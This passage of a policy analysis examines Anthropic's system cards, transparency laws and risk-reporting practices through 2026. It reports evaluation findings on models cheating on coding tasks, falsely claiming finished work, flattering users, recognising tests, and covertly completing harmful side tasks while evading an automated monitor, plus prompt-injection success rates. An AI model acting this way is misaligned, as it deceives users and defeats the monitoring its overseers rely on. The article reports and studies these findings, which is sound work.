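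### Whether the rules would have covered Opus 4.1

When Anthropic released Opus 4.1 in August 2025, SB 53 was not yet law and the June 2026 framework did not exist, so any comparison with either is hypothetical.

| Rule | When a developer must publish | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 proposal | On deploying a model or substantially revising one | Probably yes |
| SB 53 | On deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model | Unclear |
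| June 2026, introductory paragraph | On releasing a covered model or adding a major capability | Yes, if a covered model |
| June 2026, detailed provision | On releasing a materially more capable or less protected model | No |

Anthropic's July 2025 proposal would have required a system card when a new model was deployed. Anthropic gave Opus 4.1 a new name and asked customers to switch to it, which favors treating it as new. If it was only a revision of Opus 4, Anthropic could argue that the changes were not substantial enough to require a card.

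SB 53 lets the developer decide what counts as a substantial modification. If Anthropic had used the RSP's "notably more capable" threshold, Opus 4.1 would not have counted as substantially modified, though it could still have counted as new. To tell whether the law covered Opus 4.1, outsiders would also have needed to know whether its training exceeded 10^26 operations, and the addendum gives no compute figure.

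Even if the answer had clearly been yes, the report might have contained little. The law requires summaries of the risk assessments a developer carries out under its own framework, and the RSP required no further testing of Opus 4.1. Anthropic might not have had to provide those summaries in 2025, because the requirement applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. According to Amodei, Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $1 billion at the start of 2025, after rapid growth, so its 2024 revenue could have been below that threshold.

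The detailed June 2026 provision would not cover the update to Opus 4, because Anthropic found little change in dangerous capabilities and used the same level of safeguards. It also seems that the provision would not cover Claude Haiku 5.5, a later and smaller model.

Anthropic's proposed six-monthly risk reports would also cover these models, but perhaps months after customers had switched, and they would deal only with the four catastrophic risks. They would omit the findings that Opus 4.1 refused more harmful requests than Opus 4 and that it might cheat slightly more on difficult coding problems. A developer also has to test a model to know that it is not materially more capable, and under this provision the developer could leave the results out of a public card if it reached that conclusion.

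### The charge of regulatory capture

On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." Regulatory capture means shaping regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) also quoted Sacks as blaming the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder whose post had prompted the attack, called the attack "perplexing," according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

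A week later, Amodei (2025) answered in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that SB 53 exempted companies with revenue below $500 million and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. He added that harming startups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers. He repeated that Anthropic preferred a federal standard but thought AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress.

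The reply slightly overstates the exemption. A smaller company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations must still publish the basic transparency report and report serious incidents, although only large developers face the law's civil penalties for failing to do so. Few startups can afford training on that scale, so the burden on them is small.

Sacks repeated the charge on a podcast in August 2026, after leaving his White House role. Amodei, answering another speaker on the podcast, wrote in a post that Anthropic tried to design rules that slowed the leading companies and gave smaller competitors an advantage. Sacks then argued that an AI regulator would be like "a DMV", the state offices where Americans wait for driving licenses, and that models would wait for approval while China moved ahead. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*,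 mostly sided with Amodei. Kahn accepted that big companies find compliance easier, but pointed out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite extensive regulation.

Sacks's objection about queues has some merit against the stronger powers in the June 2026 framework, which include stopping a developer from deploying new models until it corrects a violation. It is a weak objection to requiring system cards, because a developer can publish them without waiting for approval. Anthropic has a commercial interest in making cards compulsory, because it already pays for them and some of its large rivals have skipped or delayed theirs. But if it were trying to burden those rivals, it would have had reason to propose its own practice as the legal minimum, and its detailed 2026 provision would require less than that.

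### Self-certification and redaction

The July 2025 proposal relied heavily on developers' honesty. A company would write its own safety plan, certify its own compliance and decide what to redact. The ban on lying would deter fraud, but it would do little about a company that tested carelessly and reported the results honestly.

Anthropic addressed part of this weakness in 2026, when it wrote that "self-assessment is not enough." It proposed requiring developers to start engaging independent evaluators, with no financial interest in them, within six months of the law's enactment. An evaluator would see the unredacted risk report and system cards and publish a review that covered, among other things, whether the redactions were appropriate. Reviewing redactions matters more under the newer proposals because both SB 53 and the June 2026 framework let developers withhold trade secrets from the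 public. California also requires developers to describe and justify each redaction, as far as they safely can, and to keep the original information for five years.

A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress weakened some of these protections. After Politico published it in October 2026, an Anthropic spokesperson said it represented the June framework's proposals, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The framework had suggested exploring licenses for evaluators, but the draft had no licensing or standards and let evaluators certify themselves, according to Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026). Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI warned that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits.

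The draft would also override SB 53 and similar state laws. In June Anthropic had said Congress should do this only if the federal rules were at least as strong as the strongest measures in its framework. Hashim thought the draft fell well short of what the risks required because Anthropic wanted to protect itself from a hostile government. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, conceded that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and said the company would revise it.

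## Full cards for lesser models, September 2025 to November 2026

After the Opus 4.1 addendum, Anthropic went back to writing a full system card for each release, even when it already had a stronger model. It published 16 cards between September 2025 and November 2026, and none was an addendum.

### The releases and their cards

In 2026 Anthropic added a Mythos class above Opus. A Fable and a Mythos with the same version number are the same model with different safeguards, and they share a system card.

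| Model | Released |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 |
| Haiku 4.5 | October 15, 2025 |
| Opus 4.5 | November 24, 2025 |
| Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | February 17, 2026 |
| Mythos Preview | April 7, 2026 |
| Opus 4.7 | April 16, 2026 |
| Opus 4.8 | May 28, 2026 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 9, 2026 |
| Sonnet 5 | June 30, 2026 |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 |
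| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | September 2026 |
| Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | November 9, 2026 |

The dates up to June 2026 come from *Anthropic's large language models*, a reference table on systems-analysis.ru that lists a card for every model from Sonnet 4.5 on. Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026) links to the cards for the next five releases, with a short summary of each. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the most recent card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, two days after the models came out.

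There is no sign that any card came out weeks after its model, as Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Willison (2025) quoted the Haiku 4.5 card on the day that model was released, and Anthropic was correcting the Opus 4.5 card on that model's release day. The cards for Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 are dated the day their models came out. For some later models, such as Opus 5.5, the hub gives only the month, so a short delay is possible.

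Anthropic published one related document, the sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6, on February 10, five days after the model's release (Anthropic, 2026). When it released Opus 4.5, Anthropic had promised such a report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5.

The real gaps are among older models. Systems-analysis.ru lists no card for Claude Instant 1.2, a small model that Anthropic released in August 2023, less than a month after agreeing to the White House commitments.

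### Fitting the tests to the model

Opus 4.8, like Opus 4.1, raised the version number by 0.1, but its card runs to more than 240 pages, over ten times the length of the Opus 4.1 addendum. The card has long chapters on alignment, the model's possible welfare, and ordinary abilities such as coding.

Anthropic described Opus 4.8 as its most capable model for general access. It had already given selected organizations a stronger model, Mythos Preview, and it judged that Opus 4.8 did "not advance the capability frontier" beyond that model. The chapter on catastrophic risks relied heavily on this judgment. Anthropic had concluded that Mythos Preview could not automate AI research on a dangerous scale, and it applied the same conclusion to Opus 4.8 because the abilities of Opus 4.8 fell between those of Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview.

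The biology results for Opus 4.8 come from automated tests. For Opus 4.5, six months earlier, Anthropic also ran a trial in which people used the model on virology tasks, and brought in expert red-teamers and a US government testing center.

A weaker model can pose a risk that a stronger one does not if more people can use it. Mythos Preview was available by invitation only, while anyone could use Opus 4.8. Anthropic therefore added two scenarios to its analysis of Opus 4.8, in which a misaligned model undermines research at other AI companies or decisions inside major governments.

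Anthropic relied even more on comparison for Haiku 5.5, its small model of October 2026. Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic treated Haiku 5.5 as meeting CB-1 after four automated tests, on which it scored about as high as Sonnet 5 or higher, but below Opus 5. Because the model was not at the frontier, Anthropic ran no tests with human experts or participants.

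For CB-2, Anthropic estimated that Haiku 5.5 was less able than Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1. None of those models met CB-2, so Anthropic concluded that Haiku 5.5 did not meet it either. This approach saves a lot of expert time and is reasonable as long as the stronger models are better at everything that matters, but any mistake about them carries over to Haiku 5.5.

In one exception to the pattern, Haiku 5.5 beat both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on part of a test that involved predicting the properties of RNA sequences. Anthropic said that the model struggled to use its predictions to design new sequences and did poorly on longer, open-ended research. Those skills are closer to what developing a weapon would take, so the exception probably does not overturn the conclusion. It still matters for safeguards, because Anthropic did not give Haiku 5.5 the broader restrictions it applies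 to Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1. Those restrictions limit some legitimate biology research because the same knowledge could do harm.

Comparison with a stronger model helps little in judging a model's behavior, as with GPT-4.1, and Anthropic tested Haiku 5.5's behavior separately. In one test, the model had to carry out a harmful side task during an assigned job without alerting an automated monitor. When the monitor had no access to the models' reasoning, Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6% of the time and Opus 5.5 49%. Haiku 5.5 often declined to try, and the monitor caught most of its attempts.

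### What the cards revealed about smaller models

Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper companion to Opus 5.5, did better than Sonnet 5 in most of Anthropic's honesty tests. In about 4,100 simulated sessions, it improved on seven of eight kinds of misleading behavior, including flattery and claiming to have finished work it had not done. It did worse than Sonnet 5 on MASK, a public test of whether a model will state something it believes to be false when a user or its instructions press it to. On factual questions, it gave more right answers but also slightly more wrong ones.

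The largest change was in Haiku's resistance to prompt injection. In Anthropic's tests on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan and the British and US government testing institutes, the rate at which attackers succeeded at least once in 15 attempts fell from 83.2% for Haiku 4.5 to 7.1% for Haiku 5.5. A business that still uses Haiku 4.5 to process emails or web pages has a strong reason to switch to Haiku 5.5.

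Attackers succeeded against Haiku 5.5 in 0.2% of coding cases and 4.0% of cases where the model used software tools, but in 24.4% of cases where it operated a computer through the screen. The overall rate for Opus 5.5 was 1.0%. Anthropic ran these tests without the extra protections in its products, so customers who use those protections should face lower rates. In a second test, an automated attacker that had succeeded in 58% of coding attempts against Haiku 4.5 succeeded in less than 0.1% of attempts against Haiku 5.5. That attacker was trained against earlier Claude models, so one trained against Haiku 5.5 might do better.

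Some upgrades were worse than their predecessors in some respects. Opus 4.8 was somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 against prompt injection in several settings, and Anthropic relied on additional safeguards to compensate. Opus 5.5 was more likely than Opus 5 to judge users' bodies when they shared a photo, for example by commenting on whether a waist was slim enough for modeling. Anthropic's standing instructions on claude.ai reduced this behavior, but developers who build on the model directly do not get those instructions, so they need to know about the problem to write their own.

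Earlier cards had included results from scenarios that tempt a model to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for a crime. The Haiku 4.5 card left out the full results. In the passage that Willison quoted, Anthropic explained that Haiku 4.5 often remarked that it was being tested, so its behavior in the scenarios was a poor guide to what it would do in reality.

This is a good reason to leave the numbers out, but it also weakens a claim in the launch announcement. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* called the model "our safest model yet" by one measure, because it showed less misaligned behavior than Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 in an automated assessment. A model that can recognize a test may behave better in that assessment too.

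### Risk reports and system cards under RSP version 3

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic adopted version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), replacing the version under which it had released Opus 4.1. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next danger level. Anthropic now argued that pausing while others continued could make the world less safe, because developers with weaker protections would then set the pace. Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry.

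Version 3 also introduced risk reports. Under version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic must publish one every three to six months. Each report covers all of the company's publicly released models and some that it uses only internally. It describes the dangers, the safeguards and the overall level of risk, and it must explain why Anthropic believes the benefits justify the risks. A system card covers one new model and how it changes the latest assessment.

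Two situations require Anthropic to publish an analysis of a single model between risk reports. The first is when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already publicly analyzed. The second is when it determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models it has already analyzed, in which case it has 30 days to publish. The analysis can appear in a system card. Anthropic itself decides whether a model meets either condition.

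The first condition probably did not apply to most of the lesser models. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 did not advance its frontier, that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5, and that Haiku 5.5 was weaker than its best models. Anthropic still published risk analyses of all four models.

Version 3.4 of the RSP does not commit Anthropic to publishing a system card for every release. It mentions the cards only in passing, for instance when it says that risk reports, unlike system cards, will not accompany each new model. In the Opus 4.8 card Anthropic wrote that "we publish a System Card with each major model release", but this describes a practice, not a commitment, and "major" is undefined. Version 2.2 had at least promised model cards for "significant new models". Anthropic therefore now publishes more than it did in mid-2025, though it has committed to less. It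 could release its next Haiku without a card and still comply with the RSP, although California's SB 53 might require a shorter report.

Risk reports would be a poor substitute for the cards of smaller models. The misalignment chapter in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is more than 60 pages long, but it concentrates on Mythos 5 and a system identified only as "Model 2", and covers all other models in about a page.

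A single risk report can correct several cards at once. In June, Anthropic described the alignment risk from Sonnet 5 as very low, and in July it used its similar assessment of Fable 5 to support its conclusion about Opus 5. In August, it raised its general estimate from very low to low because disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity tests made it less certain. The ratings in the June and July cards are therefore outdated.

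### The changed biological threshold

Anthropic rewrote the CB-2 threshold in May 2026, shortly before releasing Opus 4.8. It printed the old and new wordings side by side in the Opus 4.8 card and called the change "a clarification of the intent of our earlier threshold." Zvi Mowshowitz objected to that description.

The new threshold requires a larger contribution from the model but a less damaging weapon. Under the old wording, a model crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help" a group such as a moderately resourced team with expert support to build and use weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Under the new wording, the model must be able to substitute for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, but the weapon need only be about as damaging as COVID-19.

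Anthropic argued that its earlier reasons for placing past models below the old threshold would also place them below the new one. That may be true, but it only concerns models that were below both, and Mowshowitz is right that the change is more than a clarification. A future model could help experts a great deal without being able to replace any of them, and it might cross the old threshold but not the new one.

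Mythos 5.2 greatly helped experts in Anthropic's tests but did not replace them. Anthropic gave expert teams research tasks involving rare-earth elements and bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work unaided would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. Yet no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new.

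Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 did not meet CB-2. He asked Anthropic to explain what result would have met it, and doubted that this method would give warning before a model overcame these weaknesses.

### Corrections and self-assessment

Anthropic now puts a changelog at the front of some cards. On the day it released Opus 4.5, it corrected a statement that it had trained the model only on the public training questions from ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract puzzles. The training data had also included public test questions. Anthropic replaced the chart of public test scores with results on questions the model had not trained on. The correction was important because a model that has already seen the questions will look better than it is.

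The Fable 5 card's executive summary misstated the card's most prominent safety finding, giving the alignment risk as "low" when the detailed section gave it as "very low". Anthropic (2026) changed the summary to "very low" on June 25, 16 days after the release. It also corrected its account of how it had graded one of the capability tests. These mistakes suggest that Anthropic prepares the cards in a hurry, but the dated corrections let readers see what changed.

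A harder problem is that Anthropic tests its own products and decides what the results mean. It ran most of the evaluations of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8 itself. Opus 4.5's scores had roughly reached the point where Anthropic could no longer easily rule out the next level of risk from automated research. The company then relied partly on a survey of 18 employees, none of whom thought the model could fully replace a junior researcher working remotely. They were heavy users and knew the model well, but they worked for the company that wanted to release it. Anthropic responded by promising the sabotage reports for stronger models whether or not they crossed the threshold, so that less would depend on such a close judgment.

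The same question came up again in November 2026. Mowshowitz described Anthropic's threshold decisions as "a function of vibes", though he thought most of them were good. He disagreed with the decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for automated research, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as three times.

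The dispute is partly about definitions. The threshold can be met if AI plausibly doubles the rate at which models improve, which the policy distinguishes from doubling researchers' productivity. In July Anthropic also specified that it would not count an AI speedup that only offset a slowdown from other causes. METR's estimate does not establish whether the threshold has been met under those rules, but it is close enough to justify an outside decision.

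Anthropic used outside testers for Opus 4.8 (the UK AI Security Institute and the company Andon Labs) and Opus 5.5 (METR). The RSP provides for outside review of risk reports, but requires it only if the trust that appoints members of Anthropic's board requests it, or if a heavily redacted report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold. It does not require outside review of system cards.

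### Rivals' reports and the outside indexes

By late 2025 Anthropic's competitors had also begun reporting on upgrades more promptly. OpenAI, which had refused to publish a card for GPT-4.1, issued an addendum to its GPT-5 card when it released GPT-5.1 in November. The addendum reported new tests of how the models respond to signs of mental illness and to users who become emotionally dependent on them. The same month xAI published a card for Grok 4.1, and Google published one for Gemini 3 Pro at launch. All three documents were much shorter than Anthropic's cards.

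In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, one of two outside indexes that compare companies more broadly, experts grade developers on areas such as risk assessment, governance and information sharing. Anthropic received a C+ in July 2026, the same grade as a year earlier, even though its system cards had become longer and more regular.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) published in December 2025, measures how much a company discloses about its data, models and their use, not whether the models are safe. CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* scores each disclosure separately. For example, Anthropic earned a point for explaining how users learn that their data may go into training. A company can do well on such questions without reporting on every small upgrade.
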